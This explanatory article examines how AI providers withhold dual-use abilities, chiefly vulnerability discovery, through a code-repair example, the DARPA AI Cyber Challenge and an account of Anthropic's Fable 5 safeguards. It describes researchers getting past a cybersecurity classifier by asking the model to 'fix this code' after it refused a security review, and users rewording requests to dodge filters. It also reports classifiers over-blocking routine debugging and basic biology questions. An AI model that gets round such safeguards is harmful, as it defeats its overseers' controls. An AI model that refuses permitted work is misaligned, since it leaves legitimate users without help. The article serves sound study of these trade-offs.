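# Withholding an AI capability that ordinary tasks depend on

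## How fixing code depends on finding its flaws

Companies that provide AI models withhold some of the models' abilities from the public. To keep a model from helping anyone break into a computer system, for example, a company may train it to refuse, block requests on the subject, or reserve the ability for customers whose identity it has checked. This is fairly easy when only the harmful task needs the ability, but difficult when ordinary work needs it too. The clearest example is finding security flaws in software. Attackers look for these flaws to get into systems. Programmers encounter the same flaws as crashes and wrong results, and a model asked to repair a program often has to find the flaw first.

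A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. One definition from NIST, the US government's standards institute, covers both weaknesses that someone may exploit on purpose and weaknesses that an event may trigger by accident. For example, a customer who crashes a web page by typing a wrong number has triggered a flaw that an attacker would have looked for. Vulnerability discovery means finding such flaws, whether as the goal or in the course of other work.

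Exploits and patches both start from knowledge of a vulnerability. An exploit is code or input that uses the vulnerability to gain an effect, such as control of a machine, and a patch is a change to the code that removes it. *Information Security*, a page of course definitions from Brooklyn College, similarly describes an exploit as misusing a vulnerability and a security patch as removing or reducing one.

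Security people describe that knowledge as dual use, meaning useful both to people with legitimate aims and to people who mean harm. The label covers more than obvious hacking tools. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 article by an AI security company, puts debugging tools and code analysis on the list alongside network scanners. A provider that restricts dual-use help will sometimes block a harmless request, and such a mistake is a false positive. (The phrase has another meaning in the security trade: a warning about a flaw that turns out not to exist.)

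### A missing check, from crash to test

Suppose a shop's website keeps descriptions of its ten products in a numbered list. Programmers usually count from zero, so the places run from 0 to 9. A short function takes a number from the visitor and hands back whatever sits at that place:

```
read_item(list, position):
    return list[position]
```

Nothing here checks that the number falls inside the list. Programmers call the missing test a bounds check, and forgetting it is one of the oldest programming mistakes. MITRE's *CWE-129*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes a similar product page among its examples. If a visitor asks for place 10, the result depends on the programming language. A Java program raises an error, but a program in C, which much system software uses, may return whatever is in memory beyond the list. The consequences MITRE lists include a crash,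 exposed or altered data, and an attacker running commands on the machine.

Suppose the shop's programmer pastes the function and an error message into a chat with a model and asks for a fix without mentioning security.

Fixing code starts with the crash. UNSW's *Index Out of Bounds (Simple)*, a teaching example from an Australian university, shows a program that makes a list of ten items, numbered 0 to 9, and then tries to read item 10. This causes a "heap-buffer-overflow" error, meaning the program went past the end of a block of memory. To use this message, the model must recognise the type of failure. At this point its answer tells the programmer little that was not already on the screen, though an experienced reader can tell from the error's name that the crash might matter for security.

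Next the model has to find the cause. In a two-line function, the line that fails is also the line with the flaw, but in a large program the two can be far apart, and the model must trace where the number came from and whether anything limited it on the way. Here the number came straight from the visitor. Tracing the number this way is vulnerability discovery, even though nobody called it that in the request. The model's answer now shows where the flaw is and, more importantly, that a stranger can reach it.

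A useful explanation states exactly which inputs cause the failure, in this case any number below 0 or above 9. The lower limit is easy to miss. One of MITRE's examples is a C function that checks the number against the length of the list but allows negative numbers, which make the program read memory before the start of the list. A programmer who skims the function would probably call it safe. To explain the flaw correctly, a model must identify both limits, so its explanation discloses every input that triggers the flaw.

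The patch then takes two more lines:

```
read_item(list, position):
    if position < 0 or position >= length(list):
        stop and report an invalid position
    return list[position]
```

To write the patch, the model needs everything from the earlier steps and some idea of what the function should do with a bad number. Reporting an error is sensible. Quietly returning the first product would stop the crash but leave the shop with a new bug. The patch discloses the flaw even if the model adds no commentary, because anyone who compares the old and new versions can see which values the old one let through, and attackers read patches for this reason.

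A careful programmer also wants a test, a small program that checks the repair and guards against someone undoing it later. The test asks for place 10 in a list of ten and expects an error report. It fails on the old code, which crashes or returns something meaningless, and passes on the new code. A second test asks for place −1. The test discloses more than any other part of the answer, because the model must produce a concrete input that reliably triggers the flaw in every unpatched copy of the program. More work would be needed to turn that input into an exploit that gives someone control of a machine, but the ability to crash a server at will can do enough harm when many people rely on it.

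A provider could try to make the answer less revealing by leaving out the explanation and the test. The programmer would then have an unexplained change and no way to check it, and the two new lines would still show where the flaw had been.

### Ordinary bugs and security bugs

Bugs like the shop's often have nothing to do with security, but people who repair software for a living cannot always tell which ones do. In the Linux kernel documentation, the developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, warn that "almost any bug might be exploitable" and that this is often not evident when somebody fixes the bug.

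When that sentence was still a draft, Poimboeuf (2024) objected on the kernel mailing list that by the same logic any change might contain an undiscovered catastrophe, and asked sarcastically whether the project should open an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities for every one. The objection to labelling is fair, because a warning that applies to everything helps nobody, but it doesn't make vulnerabilities any easier to tell from ordinary bugs. A provider that wanted its model to fix ordinary bugs but hold back on vulnerabilities would have to tell them apart at the time of the request, which kernel developers often cannot do even with the finished repair in front of them. The kernel is an extreme case because so much other software runs on top of it, and a bug in a shop's product page can do harm in fewer ways.

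### One system that finds and patches

The best public evidence on how far repair depends on discovery comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the contest. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked through open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and copy) in which the organisers had planted flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the systems' code and the competition's records. They report that the final ran for about 143 hours and that each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

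According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of the total and about 80% of those found). At the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it, so the widely quoted rates of 77% and 61% are out of date. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and a competition task cost about $152.

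The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the teams patched 12. A follow-up prize paid the finalists to apply their systems to important software outside the contest, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

These systems work in nearly the same order as the debugging example. A system looks for suspicious code and tries to produce an input that makes the program fail, which the rules called a proof of vulnerability. It then works out the cause, writes a patch, rebuilds the program and runs the same input again to see whether the failure is gone. Four of the seven teams built a separate component just for working out the cause. A proof of vulnerability is essentially the test that the shop's programmer wanted, and it earned a team one or two points. A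 patch earned three to six, because the organisers weighted the scores by how much each item helps a developer.

In one project, a library for handling PDF files, four of the planted flaws remained unpatched because no system had managed to trigger them. Zhang and colleagues remark that pipelines of this kind "cannot patch what they do not find". Teams did, however, quite often find flaws without fixing them. In a library for Office documents, several teams detected seven flaws that nobody patched successfully. In a third project, the same mistake occurred at five places in one long function. Some systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five together, including places where they had never triggered a failure, so the work of repair also uncovered further flaws.

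Some evidence also points to a looser connection between finding flaws and fixing them. Three teams let their systems write patches without a triggering input for flaws that are easy to see but hard to trigger, though they limited the number of such patches because of the risk of error. The organisers had also found that some systems were good at repair but poor at discovery. The semifinal rules hurt these systems by accepting patches only for flaws that a team's own system had triggered, and for the final the organisers checked each patch against every team's findings.

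Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that nearly separated repair from discovery. They gave two simpler coding agents the triggering input and error report for each planted flaw, leaving them only the repair. One agent produced valid patches for 33 of the 63 flaws and the other for 31. Many of these were standard fixes, such as bounds checks, for flaws whose cause was clear from the error report. The researchers reviewed by hand the patches that had passed every automatic check, and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. The rejected patches often suppressed the crash without fixing the defect. For example, when a program never finished, an agent would limit the number of repetitions instead of repairing the endless loop.

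So a model doesn't have to search for a flaw that somebody else has already found, and for simple flaws this may be enough. It still has to understand the flaw, and its patches are worse when it doesn't. The agents in that experiment ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Current models would surely do better, but because they understand flaws better, which is the ability in question.

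### The problem in general terms

An ability is shared when a permitted task and a restricted task both use it. If a provider blocks a shared ability, the permitted task gets worse or fails. If the provider allows it for the permitted task, the output contains the ability's results, and whoever receives them can put them to the restricted use. This also applies outside software. Finding vulnerabilities is a shared ability for which the permitted task, fixing code, is very common and the restricted one can be very harmful.

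How much a provider loses either way depends partly on how much the permitted task relies on the shared ability to find flaws. Changing the colour of a button doesn't require it, while fixing a memory error involves little else. The loss also depends on how much of the sensitive knowledge a useful answer reveals, and the example suggests that bug fixes reveal most of it.

A model cannot tell from code alone who owns it, so limiting people to questions about their own code would not solve the problem. Telling a shop's programmer about a flaw in the shop's code harms nobody, but much of the world's important software is open source, and anyone can paste it into a chat and claim it as their own. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that might lead to responsible patching or to an attack, and acknowledges that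 restrictions have caused friction for people working in good faith.

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse in cybersecurity without severely damaging defensive work. Irregular similarly argues that any refusal policy will block some legitimate users and let some malicious ones through, so a provider has to weigh the two errors against each other.

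Irregular offers one way to reduce the problem. Knowledge at the level of an undergraduate course is easy to find elsewhere and useful to many people, so a provider gains little by withholding it. Expert techniques are scarcer, and the people who need them mostly work for organisations that can prove their identity. On this view, a provider should never restrict help with the missing bounds check, only with work that takes more skill. This seems right, but "why does this crash?" is a normal question about both a ten-line exercise and an operating system kernel, and the level of skill the answer requires becomes clear only once the model has started looking.

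### Where a provider can act

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, lists five types of safeguard, including limits on what a model can do, training in how it responds, automated detection of misuse, and control over who gets access. For a shared ability, it helps to group such safeguards by the stage at which the provider steps in, and to ask how each would affect the shop's programmer.

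The provider can act on the request before the model answers, but it must then guess what the answer will contain from the programmer's words and the pasted code. A rule that blocks every request about memory errors would block the programmer too. A narrower rule would have to infer the programmer's purpose from a message that doesn't state it. Irregular points out that people can easily reword a stated purpose or break a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces.

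A provider that acts on the response rather than the request has better information, because it can check whether the finished answer contains an input that triggers the bug. But a bug fix with a proper test will also contain one. A provider that objects to a request or an answer doesn't have to refuse outright. OpenAI, for example, lists routing the user to a less capable model among its options.

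A provider can also change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold everything the model has learned. Training a model to decline certain requests leaves the underlying ability in place. A more drastic option is to try to remove the ability altogether, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as still largely experimental. A model that could no longer detect a missing bounds check would be safe to give to anyone, but it couldn't help the programmer fix one, and the ability would be gone for all users, regardless of who they were.

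With account controls, the provider checks who the customer is and enables or disables abilities accordingly. Irregular lists several levels, from allowing a request, through allowing it with monitoring or after an identity check, to refusing it. A programmer who wants help with a crash must first complete paperwork and perhaps wait. The Frontier Model Forum adds that credentials can be fake and that small organisations may lack the staff to pass strict vetting.

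Finally, the provider could itself run the model on the shop's code and return only a patched version, without letting the programmer question the model directly. This would hide the model's reasoning and failed attempts, but the programmer could still compare the old code with the new to see what changed.

### The same model under two names

Anthropic has used most of these controls on a single line of models, and its choices since April 2026 illustrate the problem. On 7 April it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. Instead, it gave access to members of a programme for defending important software. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was available for defensive work to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain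 critical software.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

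Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest concern in its internal tests was the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. This concern, more than the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, led the company to withhold it. Anthropic also lacked safeguards it trusted to block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new ones on a less risky model first. Meanwhile, the partners would have time to repair their software before other developers' models caught up.

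Some outsiders thought the alarm excessive. Epoch AI, a research group, noted the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. That is a reasonable ground for doubting how exceptional Mythos Preview was, but one release without a disaster is weak evidence about what unrestricted access would lead to. By the time Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) on 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project.

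The origin of a model's ability to find flaws matters to anyone trying to remove it. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit vulnerabilities. It says the skill came from general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at patching.

A week after expanding Glasswing, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public. It sold the model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights. The public version, Fable 5, comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity and a few other subjects and redirect them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no redirection, and that in those sessions Fable performed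 effectively as well as Mythos. It also acknowledged that it had set the classifiers cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests.

When a programmer brings a crashing program to Fable 5, the model can therefore find the flaw, but a filter may stop it from doing so. The arrangement had been public for only days when access to both models was shut down under a US export control directive, as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic later restored access.

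## The dispute over "fix this code" in June 2026

The shutdown began with a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. US officials saw this as a way to reach the dangerous abilities of Mythos 5, while many security experts thought the model had only done ordinary repair work. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the US government had never before used export controls to block access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

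### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get round the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that works across a whole class of harmful tasks. The early complaints came from security workers, who wrote online that they could not get the model to do basic defensive tasks, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

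It is unclear whether the government had approved the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that it had (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). A source told Axios only that Anthropic had given notice several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

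Amazon's researchers tested the model within days of its release, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic what they had found. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about it that day, but also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reports. It remained unclear whether Amazon had run its tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

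On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and that other public models could do the same things. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in any country. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had suspended both models for everyone.

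The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who uses the model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights or source code, which makes it hard to call access an export. The limits also affected people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Members of Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5, although bypassing Fable 5's filters gave them nothing they did not already have. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives an example of what such users stood to lose. Mozilla had used the earlier Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which it then fixed in a single version.

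On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

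### What the Amazon researchers obtained

Katie Moussouris has given the most detailed public description of the Amazon report. She founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it.

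By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", which Fable 5 did. The researchers turned the output into scripts that test the patches through several manual steps.

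Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how someone could exploit the vulnerability, which Moussouris's description doesn't mention. Security people call such code a proof of concept. It may well be the same thing as a test script, although the name sounds much worse. A test for a patch has to trigger the flaw in an unpatched copy, just as the shop's test requests place 10 in a list of ten. But a demonstration can also do more than cause a crash, and neither Anthropic nor Moussouris described how far this one went.

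This detail may have worried the White House most. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, gave that impression in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He added that a proof of concept can give an attacker a blueprint, and that security teams need the same blueprint to protect their systems.

Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that an attacker could use the repair request too, since the model has to find the flaws before it can fix them.

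### What weaker models could do

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on other models. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. These included its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic also tested whether those three models, GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 could produce the single demonstration, and all eight could. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so producing the demonstration did not require a Mythos-class model.

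The security experts had already made a similar claim in their open letter. Stamos organised the letter, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", and it went to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on Sunday 14 June, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. By the next day about 100 people had signed, including staff of Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Zoom. The signatories wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi could do what had caused the alarm. Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report. The letter is good evidence of what security professionals were getting from other models every day, but weaker evidence of what Amazon had found.

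Anthropic had an interest in the result of its comparison, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the test. The code was a more serious limitation. Its vulnerabilities were known or planted, and a company source told Reuters that the ones found had already been patched. A problem that every model can solve doesn't show which model is strongest. The comparison therefore establishes that the researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that the other models couldn't have provided, but it doesn't establish what someone else might have got by asking Fable 5 to fix harder code.

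In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed a test of whether the reported technique provided uplift, meaning that it let people do more than they already could with other tools. The test would use real, unpatched software with a vulnerability that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would attack the software using Fable 5 and the technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the person with Fable 5 did no better, which is what thezvi expected, the technique provided no uplift. Anthropic reported no such test when it announced Fable 5's return, although it would have been much more informative than repeating the original test.

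### The government's concern

Lutnick's formal reason for the order was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. This concern had little to do with repairing code, and he did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a fuller account on X the next day, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. An official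 told Axios that the government did not object to other companies' models because none surpassed the level that Mythos had set.

Jokes about the order tended to overlook a serious argument. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, only safeguards and training to refuse keep the public from the stronger abilities. If someone can get past those safeguards by rewording a request, it is little comfort that the first result was harmless. The blogger rejects this argument but explains it well, saying that when a bear leaves its cage and eats two flowers, people worry about the open cage.

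Anthropic had given officials good reason to think Mythos was dangerous. It had warned about Mythos for two months, and even when announcing Fable 5's return it said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The signatories of the open letter disagreed, writing that such models were "not uniquely good" at these tasks. Their defence of Fable 5 therefore works even if its filters sometimes fail, while Anthropic's requires the filters to hold wherever the model is unusually capable.

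Judging by the public evidence, they did hold there. Stamos told Axios that nobody could hand Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He also said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. The repair request had unlocked one kind of task, and nobody showed publicly that it unlocked the rest. Officials maintained in their calls with Anthropic that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but they published no example.

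Later testimony did not fill the gap. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and consider them "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so of the original safeguards, it is difficult to see what justified a 90-minute deadline.

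Other motives may have played a part. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. That suspicion would be a reason to check who has Mythos, but would have no bearing on whether Fable 5 should repair code. The administration had also been in conflict with Anthropic for months over military uses of the company's models. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision, while Sacks denied that it was connected to that dispute.

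### Minor breach or normal use

Anthropic accepted that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but said the repair request had only given them access to a borderline task involving routine defensive work. The task fell within what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it sets its classifiers to block so that they miss fewer harmful ones.

The comparison with weaker models is the best support for this view, and it shows that the breach was minor. The claim that the breach fell inside the safety margin is harder to justify. Anthropic classifies finding security vulnerabilities as an ambiguous request, which the classifiers are meant to block, and the safety margin lies on the harmless side of such requests. Code that demonstrates an exploit seems to fall even further outside the margin. Anthropic allows for this by saying that a minor jailbreak may sometimes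 reach ambiguous behaviour as well.

Anthropic also called the jailbreak narrow. What it unlocked was narrow, but the request is about as general as a request to a coding model can be, and anyone can make it about any program. Finding it took no rare skill, since programmers routinely type similar requests.

For Moussouris, this is why the word "jailbreak" is wrong. Defenders need a model that fixes the bugs in a file, explains why the fix matters and writes tests to confirm that it works. She argues that the requests succeeded because they were defensive. She predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to remove it would only make the model worse at repair and weaker for defence. The developer Willison (2026) agreed in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, arguing that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

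Her account of what repair involves is hard to fault, and it matches the shop example at every step. She is less convincing when she calls the requests defensive. The researchers' requests were, but an attacker could send the same words with somebody else's code. She answers that attackers have other models anyway, including foreign and open-weight ones that US export controls cannot reach. That is a claim about uplift, and it depends on how far ahead of those models Fable 5 is.

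She does, however, identify an inconsistency in the product. Fable 5 would not look for flaws in a piece of code, but it would repair them. Either the refusal was justified and the repair revealed what it was meant to withhold, or the repair and the review were both harmless and the refusal only hindered defenders. Anthropic could make the two consistent by allowing the review or by blocking more repairs, but with the export controls in force, only blocking more repairs was likely to get its model back.

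### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic began blocking more code repairs. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report, and it says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still provide some information, but Anthropic believes this would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. As before, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice.

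Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gave no figure for the increase, so readers could not weigh it against the 99%. A post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said that some routine coding and debugging would go to the older model in the near term. Anthropic promised to refine the classifiers over the following weeks. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that the next report of this kind might cause less confusion.

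The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that such a filter does nothing about undiscovered techniques, and that Fable 5 itself can still identify the vulnerabilities. Anthropic changed the filter and left the ability in the model's weights.

Moussouris's prediction was about half right. She had thought Anthropic could not meaningfully block the technique, but it did, at least as Amazon had used it. She was right that the block would make the model less useful for repair. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

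The remedy looks odder still because the substitute model, Opus 4.8, can find every vulnerability in the Amazon report and write the demonstration too, according to Anthropic's own comparison. Someone who repeats the experiment and triggers the new classifier may therefore get much the same result from Opus 4.8. The classifier can stop an attacker from using Fable 5 to find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, but a programmer whose debugging request it blocks by mistake loses help with those same flaws.

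## Blocking a whole subject

The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report targets one way of getting help with vulnerabilities. Providers also use topic filters, which block every request on a subject, whatever its purpose. A topic filter on cybersecurity blocks both a student revising for an exam and a criminal planning a break-in.

Fable 5 came out in June with filters of this kind on several subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report, lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers), and the development of frontier AI (the most advanced models).

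### Filters outside the model and refusals inside it

Classifiers outside the Fable 5 model filter requests and send the blocked ones to an Opus model. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 instead get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

A provider can also train the model to refuse by rewarding it for declining certain requests, until it declines them without a second system. Because the model reads the whole conversation and writes the refusal itself, it can in principle take context into account. Anthropic calls this harmlessness training and gives outside testers versions of its models with and without it.

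The two methods differ most when a provider wants to make an exception. Anthropic turned Fable 5 into Mythos 5 for its security partners by switching off the cybersecurity filter, without changing the weights. It has no such switch for trained refusal. For many of its biology tests, it used a separate version of the model without the harmlessness safeguards, and even that version showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the sensitive tasks. Customers who get a model without the filters still get the trained refusals. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the later Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as Anthropic's other recent models.

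An outside filter is also easier to correct, since the provider can retrain a small classifier without changing the model. But either method can block too much, depending on how the provider designs it. A model trained to refuse all questions about viruses refuses the same harmless questions that a filter on the whole subject would block.

### Why the subject is a poor guide

A topic filter can block requests that don't use the shared ability while allowing ones that do. If a student asks a model what a bounds check is for and why attackers care about missing ones, the filter blocks the question because it is plainly about security, even though any textbook has the answer and the model would not have to find a flaw in anything. If the shop's programmer pastes in the crashing function and asks for a fix, the filter allows the request because it doesn't mention security, and the model finds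 a vulnerability and writes a test that triggers it.

Amazon's researchers found the same gap when Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but would fix it. A provider can close the gap by widening the filter to cover debugging, but the wider filter would also block much of what people want a coding model for.

Subject filters also misfire outside software. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch, the question went to the weaker model instead. Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards.

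People also adapt to a block by rewording their requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes AI researchers who said, perhaps jokingly, that Fable 5 helped them once they changed their vocabulary. If harmless users can learn which words to avoid, attackers can too.

Providers filter by subject anyway because a subject is much easier to recognise than a purpose. A question about a virus is usually recognisable as one, but users often give no reason for asking or give a false one.

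### Biology on Fable 5

Anthropic's earlier models had a filter that blocked a small set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, the company added a far broader filter, which sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that it was no longer sure the narrow filter was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and it worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very dangerous research.

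One of Anthropic's tests came from gene therapy, which uses simple viruses to carry genes into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not explicitly trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The company warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

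Another test paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. According to the results that thezvi quotes, two of the three non-specialist pairs outdid all the specialist pairs, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample was tiny and nobody did the work without AI for comparison, but the result suggests that the model can make up for a good deal of missing expertise. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

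Dangerous biology is hard to separate from legitimate biology. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and adds that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The company therefore blocked almost all biology at launch, knowing that this would turn away many legitimate users. It says the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the filter.

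Anthropic refined the classifier in early August, about two months after launch. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would allow them. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

Fable 5 now answers many more everyday questions about health and biology. It can explain a lab result or a symptom, help students, and give doctors and nurses more support with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked, so the model can't be used for professional biology research or drug development. Requests in those areas go to Opus 5, which replaced Opus 4.8 as the substitute model for biology.

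Anthropic said that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks, the requests handed to the weaker model, by about 85% across its products. A month later it described the same improvement more narrowly, as the filter firing 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the first description is right, most of what the filter had been blocking was material that Anthropic no longer saw a need to block. The second figure doesn't measure how often the filter still stops researchers. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "generally" still catch harmful and dual-use research requests, but gave no rate.

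Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task. Some users remained unimpressed, and the article quotes a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

The revised filter still works by subject, but the subjects are narrower. A vaccine researcher with an honest question about a virus is treated as before and must apply for verified access to use the stronger model. Anthropic kept the research block for Fable 5.1 in September, although it again judged the model to be below the threshold for novel weapons. In November it announced Fable 5.2 with what it called strong biology safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

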